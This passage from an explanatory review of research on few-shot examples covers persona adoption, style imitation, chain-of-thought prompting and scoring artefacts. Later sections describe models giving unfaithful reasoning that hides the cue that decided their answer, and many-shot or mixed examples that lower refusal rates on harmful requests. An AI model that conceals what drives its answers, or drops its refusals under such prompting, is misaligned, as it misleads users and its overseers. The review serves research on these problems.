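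Taking logarithms turns the rule's product into a sum, so the log odds of the persona equal a starting value, $b$, plus the evidence from the examples. For a persona the model rarely adopts, $b$ is negative. A value of −6 means odds of about 400 to 1 against, and −3 means about 20 to 1 against.

Bigelow and colleagues assume that the evidence depends on how many of the example answers disagree with each hypothesis. In their prompts, every answer fits the persona. With $N$ examples, the persona therefore has no mismatches and the alternative has $N$. A learner that gave each example equal weight would gain evidence in proportion to $N$, but earlier studies found that language models gain less and less from additional text. To allow for this, the researchers multiply $N$ by a discount, $N^{-\alpha}$, and the log odds become

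$$\log o = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the returns diminish. If $\alpha$ is 0, every example counts equally. If it is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of $N$, so doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

The sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve, converts the log odds into the probability of the persona, $c$, given the examples, $x$:

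$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\log o}}$$

The probability is 50% when the log odds are zero. Solving for $N$ gives the crossover, the number of examples beyond which the persona is more likely than not:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

(One equation in the paper has minus signs in front of both terms of the log odds. With the usual sigmoid, that would make the persona less likely with each example, so it must be a slip.)

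### A worked case

Suppose that $\gamma$ is 1.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.5 for the captain. The table compares a model that starts at $b = -6$ with one that starts at $b = -3$. All these numbers are invented.

| Examples | Log odds, b = −6 | Probability | Log odds, b = −3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −3 | 5% |
| 4 | −3 | 5% | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | −1.5 | 18% | 1.5 | 82% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 3 | 95% |
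| 25 | 1.5 | 82% | 4.5 | 99% |
| 36 | 3 | 95% | 6 | 99.8% |

For the first model, the crossover is $(6/1.5)^2 = 16$ examples. The first example adds 1.5 to the log odds and the sixteenth adds only 0.19, yet the early examples barely change the probability because the sigmoid is nearly flat at its ends and steep in the middle. The first four examples raise the probability by 5 points and the next twelve raise it by 45, although both groups add 3 to the log odds. A developer might try four examples, see little sign of the captain, add twelve more and find that the chatbot answers as the captain half the time.

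Raising $b$ from −6 to −3 lowers the crossover from 16 examples to 4. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the formula squares the ratio, so halving the distance quarters the number of examples required. A modest difference in starting point between two models, or two versions of one model, could therefore make the same prompt produce a persona in only one of them.

The constants can be estimated from a model's answers. If 5% of the answers fit the captain with 4 examples and 50% do with 16, the log odds are −3 and 0. Assuming that $\alpha$ is 0.5, the log odds rise by 3 as the square root of $N$ rises from 2 to 4, so $\gamma$ is 1.5 and $b$ is −6. The formula then predicts 95% with 36 examples, and measuring the rate there would test the assumption about $\alpha$. Low rates take many queries to measure. If 10 of 200 answers fit the captain, a repeat could easily give 6 or 14 by chance, which would put the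 log odds at −3.5 or −2.6.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one each for psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question presented a statement and asked whether the model would say it. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model couldn't appear to adopt the persona by always agreeing. The prompts contained between 0 and 128 of these questions, formatted as earlier exchanges in which the assistant had given the persona's answers. The researchers then measured the probability the model gave to the persona's answer to a new question. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

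The researchers also changed the starting point directly with activation steering. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal vectors for answers that fitted the persona and answers that didn't, then added a multiple of this difference at one layer while the model ran. Within a certain range, steering acted like a change in $b$. Steering towards the persona reduced the number of examples required to produce it, and steering away increased that number. Very strong steering made the answers drift towards chance, even with many examples.

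For each model and persona, the researchers fitted the formula to the results at most steering strengths and used it to predict the rest. The average correlation between predicted and actual probabilities across the five personas was 0.98 for Llama, 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The formula also predicted the crossovers well, with correlations of 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

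These figures are weaker evidence for the formula than they seem. The formula predicted the same persona in the same model at new steering strengths, so the test doesn't show that constants from one persona or model work for another. Many of the probabilities were also close to 100%, so any S-shaped curve that rises in about the right place would correlate well with them. The researchers also chose personas that they expected models to resist at first and adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so the results provide little evidence about personas that models never fully adopt.

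The pattern extended beyond these five sets. Llama 3.1 70B adopted the personas after only a few examples, much faster than the smaller models, and the correlation was again 0.98. The correlation was 0.87 for traits that models show readily, such as an interest in science, and 0.96 in a test with systematically switched sentiment labels. However, the model needed many more examples to adopt the switched labels than to adopt a persona. The crossover depends heavily on the model and the behaviour, so the 16 in the worked case isn't a rule of thumb.

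These experiments use yes-or-no answers, so they don't measure surface style such as length, warmth or vocabulary. The new questions also came from the same set as the examples. In the library, this would be like showing the model the captain's views on several machines and then asking about another machine, but never about sailing. The results show that an attitude spreads to new statements about the same trait, but they don't show whether it also affects unrelated questions, as a persona would.

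Another limit is that the formula allows for only two possibilities, the persona and everything else. The captain's examples could also fit a bored librarian imitating a captain, or anyone who dislikes computers, and these characters would answer some questions differently.

The formula describes averages. Each data point combines 100 random sequences of examples, each followed by a random question. An average probability of 50% with 16 examples, for example, could mean either that every sequence produces the persona about half the time, or that half the sequences produce it almost every time and the other half almost never. In the second case, the choice and order of the examples could determine which character a visitor meets.

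### From yes-or-no answers to written text

Free text doesn't always add evidence steadily in one direction. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave a model stories one sentence at a time and asked it after each sentence to rate how happy or sad the story was, from 0 to 10. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and rose again when he rescued the creatures trapped there. They note that a model's behaviour can change much less regularly with free text than with a list of examples. However, they measured the model's judgement of a story's mood, not the mood of its own writing.

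A small test by Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, did use written answers. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, commented on machine-written C++ programs in one of six styles from Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify kinds of thinking. Feedback in the "evaluate" style judges how well the code works, while "create" feedback might suggest combining two loops into one. More examples of a style made the model more likely to write in it. One "evaluate" example was enough to get most of the feedback in that style, but with one "create" example, most of it still came out as "analyze" or "evaluate".

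The formula would predict this if Phi-3-mini started with a much higher $b$ for "evaluate" than for "create". But Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas didn't fit such a curve, and they report the effect of examples only in a chart. The styles also differ in the substance of the feedback, not only in tone.

Even classifying these styles is difficult. In another experiment, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas used the same kind of steering as for the personas to push a model towards "create" feedback, then asked two other models to classify the results. GPT-4o classified 8.3% of them as "create" and Claude classified 19.1% that way. Such a large difference between judges could hide a real effect of the examples, which is one more reason to check a judge against human ratings.

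In *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested how well models imitate an individual author's style. They asked Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write paper titles and news headlines and to paraphrase tweets as a particular person would, with 50 people per task. One method put five excerpts of the person's writing in the prompt, with an instruction to imitate the style. Another fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each person. The scores below measure word overlap between the output and a reference text, from 0 to 1.

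| Task | Qwen3 8B, five excerpts | Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, five excerpts | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper titles | 0.372 | 0.461 | 0.283 | 0.382 |
| Tweets | 0.337 | 0.388 | 0.203 | 0.281 |
| News headlines | 0.105 | 0.114 | 0.109 | 0.115 |

Fine-tuning scored higher every time, but it used up to 50 texts per person and went through them 40 times, so the comparison doesn't show which method makes better use of the same material. There is also no score for a prompt without excerpts, so the table doesn't show how much the five excerpts helped.

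Zhang and colleagues tried up to 20 excerpts and report that performance peaked at five, although they give no scores for the other numbers. They suggest that further excerpts added little information about the author's style or made the prompt too long for the models to use well. This need not conflict with a formula in which every example makes a persona more likely, because the two studies measure different things. Zhang and colleagues measured word overlap with the real titles, and a title can score well by naming the right subject even if it doesn't sound like the author. A model could therefore sound more and more like an author while its scores fell, for instance if it borrowed topics from the excerpts.

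Zhang and colleagues asked two people to judge style, including tone and phrasing, in 50 pairs of outputs. Each pair compared fine-tuning with the paper's own method, which adjusts token probabilities during generation, so the raters did not judge outputs from the prompts with excerpts. The best number of examples for tone is therefore still uncertain. A developer can find it for one application by having people blindly rate answers from prompts with, say, two, five and ten examples.

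### How examples differ from fine-tuning inside the model

Examples and fine-tuning can produce similar answers in different ways. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied this in 18 language models in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. Their tests included four traits, each requiring the model to answer every question in a given language, persona or format. For fine-tuning, they mainly used LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

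For each input $x$, they compared the model's internal vectors before and after adaptation and split the difference into two parts:

$$h_{\text{adapted}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x) = \bar{F} + \tilde{F}(x)$$

The shared part, $\bar{F}$, is the average change over all inputs. The remainder, $\tilde{F}(x)$, depends on the input. If a persona made the same change for every input, the shared part would be enough to produce it.

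LoRA came close to this. When the researchers replaced what LoRA added at each point in the network with its average over inputs, the models kept 88% of their improvement on the four traits. When they removed the average and kept the rest, 33% remained. (The two figures needn't add up to 100%, because later layers combine the parts in complicated ways.)

With examples in the prompt, the shared part preserved less of the improvement than it did with LoRA, and its direction was nearly unrelated to LoRA's. Gröger and colleagues conclude that examples produce similar behaviour in a way that depends more on the input.

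A persona that comes from examples might therefore be less consistent from question to question than a fine-tuned one. The internal measurements don't prove this, but a tester can check by scoring each question separately. The captain might answer questions about the printer in character but revert to a plain voice for a question about tax forms, and the average score could still look respectable. A formula that predicts the average accurately doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't describe individual questions.

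### Testing order and format on their own

Most of the evidence so far comes from changing the content or number of the examples, so the claim that order or format alone can change tone is still untested. Cobbina and Zhou's experiment with news summaries comes closer because it changed only the position of the examples, but it measured wording, not tone.

A proper test would keep the same examples and reorder them. *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* used a suitable design, rearranging the emotions within fixed sets of examples. For the library, the developer could mix plain answers with the captain's and change only which ones come last.

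The formula gives a baseline for this test. If $k$ of the $N$ examples fit the captain and the rest don't, the assumption about mismatches gives

$$\log o = b + \gamma N^{-\alpha}\,(k - (N - k))$$

The formula doesn't include the order of the examples, so it predicts the same probability for every arrangement, as it would for an ideal learner. With the constants from the worked case and $b = -6$, 36 captain examples give a probability of 95%. Replacing any six of them with plain ones lowers it to 50%. If the captain appears much more often when the plain examples come first than when they come last, order has an effect that the formula leaves out. The drop to 50% is only a prediction, because every example in the persona experiments fitted the persona.

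An order effect would be easiest to detect near the crossover, where the probability of the persona is 50%. If a new order adds 1 to the log odds, it would raise a probability of 50% to 73%, but 95% only to 98% and 5% only to 12%. A developer who tests order with a prompt full of captain answers could wrongly conclude that order never matters, because the persona is already so likely that a new order barely changes its probability.

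The developer can use the same examples to test the effect of format by keeping their order fixed, changing the separators or the capitalisation of the field names, and asking the questions about opening hours, computers and sailing again. Changing "Answer:" to "ANSWER:" alters only the format, but changing it to "Captain's reply:" also identifies the speaker, so a shift in tone would not be surprising.

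## How examples change reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced few-shot chain of thought, in which the examples show the working as well as the answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary example gives only the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought example first works out that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model must then work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. After the ordinary example, the model answers 27, but after the worked one it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

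With eight worked examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model set a record on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, beating a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for such problems. Worked examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on this benchmark, compared with examples that gave only the answer. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with answer-only examples. Worked examples did little for single-step problems.

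One test kept the same steps but put them after the answer in each example, and accuracy was about the same as with no steps. The model had already answered by the time it wrote the steps, so they couldn't affect the answer. Another test replaced the steps with a row of dots to see whether a longer reply was enough, and this didn't help either. The style of the steps mattered much less. Three people independently wrote steps for the same examples, one of them added a terser version, and all four sets led to far higher accuracy than examples that gave only the answer. The order of the examples also made little difference on maths, and the same was largely true of GPT-5 nano in a later test on GSM8K.

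### Right answers, sound steps and honest steps

New examples can change the final answer, the steps before it, or the connection between the two. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which LaMDA 137B, another Google model, reached the right answer. The steps were also correct in 48, while the other two reached the answer by chance. Of 50 solutions with wrong answers, 23 were nearly correct, with only a minor mistake such as an arithmetic error. Better examples could therefore improve the steps without changing the score.

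The connection between steps and answer is harder to check. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a prompt contains several maths questions with two options each, and (B) is right every time. The last question is how many candles someone has left after buying three boxes of six and giving four away, and the options are (A) 14 and (B) 18. The model writes "3 × 6 = 18, so the answer is (B)". This looks like a failure to subtract the four candles. But if the model answers (A) after a tester moves some of the examples' right answers to (A), the run of (B)s probably caused the mistake, and the written steps are unfaithful. The tester can discover this only by changing the examples and comparing the answers, not by reading the steps.

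### The scoring error on GSM8K

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, asked whether worked examples still help newer models with maths. They tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion, two Gemma 2 models and Ministral 8B, along with the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. All were versions trained to follow instructions. They used the full test sets of GSM8K (1,319 problems) and MATH (5,000 problems from high-school competitions).

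Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a command that draws a box around it. The model therefore produced a chain of thought even in the zero-shot condition, so the experiment measures the effect of adding worked examples, not the effect of reasoning itself.

The apparent benefit of examples on GSM8K came from how replies were scored. Common evaluation programs such as OpenCompass take the last number in a reply as the answer. In one zero-shot reply, the model put the correct answer, 6, in a box, but the program extracted 12 and marked the reply wrong. The worked examples end with a sentence that gives the answer, so a model that copies this ending avoids this error. When the researchers extracted the boxed number instead, the zero-shot prompt scored higher than all the few-shot prompts.

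That first comparison applied the correction only to the zero-shot prompt, which could have biased the result in that prompt's favour. The later ones applied it to every prompt, and most still showed no benefit from examples. Eight examples did about as well as none or worse, whether the researchers picked them at random or by one of several methods that favour similar, varied or complex problems. Changing the number of examples sometimes put a few-shot prompt ahead on GSM8K, but only by about 0.2 points, or roughly three questions. On MATH, nearly all the few-shot prompts did worse than the zero-shot one.

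The exceptions were three weaker models, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B, which improved significantly with examples even after the correction, so their gain can't come from a more convenient format. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the examples supply steps these models have trouble producing on their own. Size alone doesn't explain which models benefit, because Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without examples, while the larger but older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B did better with them. Newer models were probably trained on so many step-by-step solutions that a few more in the prompt add little.

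The researchers conclude that worked examples mainly set the format of a strong model's output. Part of an apparent change in ability came from the scoring program, as in the wider dispute over templates.

### Blanked and scrambled examples

Cheng and colleagues tested which parts of the examples mattered by replacing them with "xxx" in stages. They replaced the questions first, then the solutions except for the closing phrase "So the answer is", and finally that phrase too. Accuracy on GSM8K fell at each stage and returned to the zero-shot level once everything was replaced. This test used the original scoring, which took the last number in the reply as the answer, so it shows that the closing phrase and the rest of the solution helped the model end its reply in the expected way, but not that they helped it reason.

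A second set of tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. Besides the traditional examples, the researchers tried solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. R1's solutions are much longer and include doubts and checks. The researchers then replaced half the text with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. In the prompts they print, they changed only the solutions and left the example questions intact. Accuracy didn't fall significantly in most cases. The 72B model sometimes did as well or slightly better with half the text replaced by "XXX".

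Undamaged solutions from the stronger models were generally better examples than the traditional ones. With six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max, the 72B model scored higher on MATH than it did zero-shot. But most prompts with solutions from stronger models brought little or no gain over the zero-shot prompt, and the models didn't learn to check their own work from R1's solutions.

The researchers infer that strong models tend to ignore the examples. They also show that Qwen2.5 7B paid little attention to the examples while writing its answer. Low attention is weak evidence that a model ignores the examples, because the vectors for the query already contain information from them, so the model doesn't have to attend to them again.

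One of their own results is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models ignore examples. Llama 3.1 8B made almost the same number of mistakes on GSM8K with eight examples as with none, but often on different questions. Their counts of mistakes give this table:

| | Right with eight examples | Wrong with eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right with no examples | 1,045 | 91 |
| Wrong with no examples | 92 | 91 |

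Accuracy was 86.1% without examples and 86.2% with them, but 183 questions, or 14%, changed between right and wrong. Adding examples clearly affected the answers, but it's less clear whether their content mattered, because even a trivial change to a prompt can send a long chain of thought in another direction. Comparing intact and blanked examples question by question would help to settle this. If blanked examples changed as many answers as intact ones, the content of the solutions would have little to do with the changes.

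The researchers also mention that examples can push Ministral 8B towards simpler reasoning than it would otherwise use. In that case the model is copying the examples too closely rather than ignoring them.

### Three ways to write the same solution

Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of copying directly in *LittleLearner*. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model, also called LittleLearner, only on text suitable for American elementary schools, so they had a good idea of what it had and hadn't seen. They then trained it further on reading questions and worked maths problems, and gave it three solved examples for each type of problem. Every version of the prompt used the same example questions, and only the style of the solutions changed.

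In one question, Leo finds 27 stones, gets 11 more from his sister and gives 13 to a friend. The prose solution describes each step in a sentence, the compact one contains only equations, and the third gives just the answer.

| Examples | Accuracy, elementary problems | Accuracy, later grades | Average reply (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 6.0% | 352 |
| Prose solutions | 36.8% | 5.9% | 374 |
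| Equations only | 17.0% | 1.6% | 99 |
| Answers only | 9.2% | 0.2% | 41 |

(The paper gives the same three lengths for the examples themselves. This is probably a slip, since the prose solution it prints is only about half as long as stated.)

The model copied the examples' style even when this made it much less accurate. Examples that gave only answers kept the model from using an ability it had. It mostly stopped writing out steps and lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on elementary problems. Examples with prose solutions raised accuracy by less than 3 points, probably because the model already wrote similar solutions without them. No style helped with problems from later grades, so the examples couldn't give the model a new ability.

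These results are compatible with the finding that strong models gain little from worked examples. LittleLearner is small, and the example solutions given to the stronger models mostly contained steps or damaged text, alongside an explicit instruction to reason. Neither study shows what a strong model does when it is told to reason in steps but its examples contain only answers. A developer can check this easily by comparing the length and accuracy of replies with and without the examples. If the replies are much shorter with the examples, the examples may have stopped the model from reasoning.

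### Using information the model already has

Examples can be more useful when the task is unfamiliar. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* with a puzzle about a hidden map. In one version, each square of a 4 × 4 grid holds a different fruit. The model never sees the grid. It gets a list of 48 to 80 fruits in the order someone would pass them on a random walk between neighbouring squares. It then sees a few pairs of fruits, such as lime and fig, where the second is two squares to the right of the first, and has to make the same move from another fruit. To do this properly, it must work out the grid from the walk.

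Each demonstration in this experiment is a solved puzzle with its own walk and pairs. The fruits are in different places each time, so copying an earlier answer doesn't work. The experiment tested three Qwen3 models with between 0 and 32 demonstrations on five map shapes. More demonstrations led to higher accuracy for every model and shape, although each addition helped less than the one before. Demonstrations helped even when their maps had a different shape from the one in the query.

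The researchers then looked for the map inside the models by training a probe, a simple program that predicts from the models' internal vectors which fruits are neighbours. The probe worked equally well with and without demonstrations, so the models had built a map of the grid either way. Next, the researchers removed the map information from the vectors and measured how much further the probability of the right answer fell than when they removed an equal amount of unrelated information. This difference was larger when the prompt contained demonstrations, which suggests that the demonstrations helped the models use a map they had already built rather than build a better one.

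Matsutani and colleagues say this is only part of the explanation. The models may also have learned shortcuts, such as ruling out some of the candidates. The models picked their answers without writing a chain of thought, so the experiment concerns reasoning inside the model, not the steps a user can read.

The researchers also found improvements in more practical tasks, including choosing actions on websites and making legal moves in the board game Othello. Their results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the model has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids, are harder to interpret. The models rarely solved a whole puzzle, so the score is the percentage of correct squares. Copying the input grid would score 51% on the first version of the benchmark and 57% on the second.

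A GSM8K problem states in words what to calculate, and recent models have been trained on many such problems. The fruit puzzle defines its task only through examples. That difference could explain why examples help much more with the puzzle, but this is a guess because the two studies used different models and prompts.

### Copying false examples

Wrong examples can make a model fail a question it would otherwise answer correctly. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied where in the model this happens. They tested 11 language models with up to 20 billion parameters on 14 text classification tasks. In the main test, they swapped the labels consistently, so every example of a given category had the same wrong label.

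With 40 examples, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 points less accurate with the swapped labels than with correct ones. Its accuracy fell by 15 points with random labels and by 12 with half of the labels swapped. The drop from random labels is larger than the average Min and colleagues found with 16 examples, which fits the observation that the gap tended to grow as the researchers added examples.

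The researchers used the logit lens to follow the model's progress towards an answer. It converts the vector after any layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. From a point called the critical layer, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. This split occurred between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on almost every task, around layer 9 in Pythia 6.9B, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 2 7B.

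Halawi and colleagues traced the effect to attention heads, the units within a layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. When they switched off all the heads in the late layers, GPT-J regained much of the accuracy it had lost when given wrong examples.

| Average accuracy | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, late heads off | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late heads off |
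|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 54.2% | 54.1% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 61.7% | 60.9% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gain is clear for GPT-J and doubtful for GPT-2 XL. GPT-NeoX didn't gain at all. In a more selective test, the researchers switched off only five heads, which attended to the wrong labels of similar examples. This reduced the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples by an average of 38.9% and hardly affected accuracy with correct examples.

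The researchers interpret this as the model computing the right answer and then copying a wrong one. The model may instead have learned the swap as a rule, as large models did with reversed labels. GPT-J gave the swapped label more and more often instead of making random errors, which is consistent with both readings. The late layers may be where a model applies the rule in the examples, whether that rule is true or false.

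A later study supports this broader view with a different task. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave six newer models sums whose answers were always one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. The models then had to complete a new sum, such as 3 + 3, which makes 7 under the same rule. The correct answer under this rule never appeared among the example answers, so a model couldn't succeed by copying one of them. All six models learned to add the extra one, and did so more reliably with more examples. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) were nearly perfect with eight examples.

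In Gemma 2 9B, this behaviour depended on six attention heads. With 16 examples, the model followed the false rule 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced these heads' output with the output the same heads produced after correct sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Changing six randomly chosen heads had little effect. The model seems to work out the ordinary sum first, and the six heads then add one. Ye and colleagues found similar groups of heads in three other models. In Llama 2 7B, they were in layers 29 to 31, close to the end.

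The examples affected these models' answers even though the task was arithmetic. The solved GSM8K problems may have had less effect because they agreed with what the models would have done anyway. Blanking such an example removes little new information, whereas a false sum contradicts the model's usual answer.

### Patterns that the steps don't mention

The candle question, where (B) was right in every example, resembles an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They arranged the options in multiple-choice examples so that the correct one was always in the same place. The answers in the examples were still correct, but the models became less accurate on new questions. Their explanations contained plausible reasons for choosing the option in that place and didn't mention the pattern.

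Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran similar tests on three reasoning models: QwQ 32B Preview, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models get extra training to solve problems with long chains of thought. The comparison group was seven ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model answered MMLU exam questions with and without a cue that pointed to one of the options. When the cue changed the model's answer to that option, another language model judged whether the chain of thought mentioned the cue's influence. Repeating the cue alone didn't count.

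One of the seven cues was a pattern in the format of the examples. Each example had a black square next to the correct option, and the query had one next to an option that could be wrong. Other cues included a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, a long argument for one option, and an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

| How often the model admitted the cue's influence | Best ordinary model | QwQ | Gemini | DeepSeek-R1 |
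|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 13% | 47% | 68% | 59% |
| Black square in the examples | 3% | 17% | 35% | 25% |
| Long argument | 2% | 16% | 47% | 34% |
| Supposed earlier answer | 0% | 10% | 0% | 6% |

The reasoning models mentioned most cues much more often than ordinary models did, but even the best of them failed to mention the black square in nearly two thirds of the cases where it changed the answer. In another test, one example repeated the query's question with a wrong answer, and the prompt warned that some labels might be wrong. Gemini mentioned the wrong example's influence 49% of the time, compared with 2% for the best ordinary model. When a user asked "Are you sure?", all the models mentioned the question's influence very rarely or never.

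None of the seven cues uses the pattern in which the correct option is always in the same position. The black square comes closest, because it also recurs across correct examples. But a model can name a visible mark more easily than a position, so the results for the square may be a poor guide to how often reasoning models would mention a pattern of positions.

Following the square isn't always a mistake, because the examples suggest that it marks the right answer. In some chains of thought, the model gave this as its reason for choosing an option it had calculated to be wrong. A chain of thought is unfaithful when the model follows the square but gives a different reason.

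Some of the switched answers that don't mention the cue may also have switched by chance. Chua and Evans found that 1% to 5% of answers switched without any cue, while the cues typically switched 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers. Suppose that 100 of 500 answers switch to the option with the square, and the model mentions the square in 25 of them. If reruns of the unchanged prompt suggest that 15 of those switches are noise, the square caused only about 85. The model then mentioned the square in about 29% of the switches the square caused, not 25%.

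Chua and Evans suspect that ordinary models are less open because of their training. Developers often train them with reward models, which score whole replies for quality, and a reply that admits to following a hint may score lower than one that gives a confident false explanation. When Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to act as a reward model, it rated the unfaithful replies higher. This is only indirect evidence, since GPT-4o isn't the reward model that any of these developers used.

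These experiments also bear on whether reasoning models need examples at all. Cheng and colleagues used R1's solutions as examples but tested no reasoning models, and they leave open how best to use examples with them. The black square experiment shows that reasoning models can still pick up accidental patterns from a few-shot prompt. A long chain of thought gives the model a chance to detect the pattern, but the model may still follow it or fail to mention it.

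In more recent work on planted cues, larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before special training. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and three Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. The cues were mostly hints, such as an expert's opinion or a leaked answer key, rather than patterns across examples. On questions with two options, one group of cues changed 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers and another group changed 16%.

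The training rewarded a model for writing steps from which another model could predict the first model's answer to a changed question, such as one without the cue. It improved detection of a cue's influence by 35 points, on a measure that also penalises false alarms. Describing the test in the prompt or telling the model to reason for longer helped less. The training did not carry over to cues against an option instead of for it. A developer who only asks the model to mention any patterns it follows shouldn't rely on the answer.

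Unfaithful reasoning can also appear without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gave 15 leading models pairs of yes-or-no questions that differed only in the order of the two things they compared. The models sometimes answered "No" to both questions, which can't be right, and changed their arguments to justify each answer. Signs of the bias were present inside the model before it wrote its reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that tests with planted cues look for a single influence that the researchers chose in advance, so a model could mention every black square and still leave out something else that decided its answer.

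## How examples change refusal and compliance

Examples can also change whether a model agrees to a request. Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that models refuse less often as a prompt includes more examples of unwanted behaviour. Most few-shot prompts contain only harmless examples, such as the library's answers about opening hours, but these also show an assistant doing what the user asks. A developer might reasonably worry that twenty helpful answers make a chatbot more willing to comply with requests it should refuse.

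In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested language models with prompts that mixed ordinary examples, in which the assistant helps with a harmless request, and unwanted examples, in which it complies with a request it should have refused.

### Three hypotheses about helpful examples

Let $N_b$ be the number of ordinary examples, $N_h$ the number of unwanted ones, and $P$ the probability that the model doesn't refuse a new harmful request. Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses:

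- Total count: $P = f(N_b + N_h)$. The examples teach a general rule that the assistant complies, so the two kinds are interchangeable.
- Harmful count: $P = f(N_h)$. The model already helps with harmless requests, so ordinary examples tell it nothing new.
- Joint count: $P = f(N_b, N_h)$. Both numbers matter, but not equally. Ordinary examples might make the model more cooperative in general, which Dai and Patel call amplification. Or they might strengthen the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant and so lead to more refusals, which they call dilution.

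The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-20b and OLMo 3.1 32B. OLMo's developers also publish versions from earlier stages of its training. Each model received 1,404 harmful requests from three public safety benchmarks twice, with different random examples each time, for a total of 2,808 replies per condition. The WildGuard classifier labeled each reply as a refusal or not. With no examples in the prompt, the share of replies that weren't refusals was 10.3% for gpt-oss, 15.7% for OLMo, 22.4% for Gemma and 33.8% for Llama.

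Dai and Patel tested the total-count hypothesis, that only the total number of examples matters, by holding the total fixed and varying the share of unwanted examples. The share made a clear difference in Llama, Gemma and OLMo at every total from 4 to 128. These three models showed the same trend when the ordinary examples came from other sources, including harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, so neither topic nor length explains it.

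Dai and Patel also reject the total-count hypothesis for gpt-oss, but on much weaker evidence. The model's compliance rate stayed low throughout, and the differences were significant only at some totals, or at none when the rewritten harmless requests were used. It is safer to conclude that examples of either kind hardly affected this model.

### Working the coefficient

The next test held the number of unwanted examples at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of ordinary ones. Dai and Patel fitted a logistic model to the results:

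$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

The left-hand side is the log odds of compliance. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures the effect of ordinary examples. If it is zero, only the unwanted examples matter. If it is negative, ordinary examples dilute the effect of the unwanted ones, and if it is positive, they amplify it.

For Gemma, $\beta_2$ is −0.201. Suppose the model complies with 50% of harmful requests when there are no ordinary examples, so the log odds are zero. With 32 ordinary examples, $\log(N_b + 1)$ rises from 0 to $\log 33$, or about 3.50. The log odds fall by 0.201 × 3.50 = 0.70, and the new rate is

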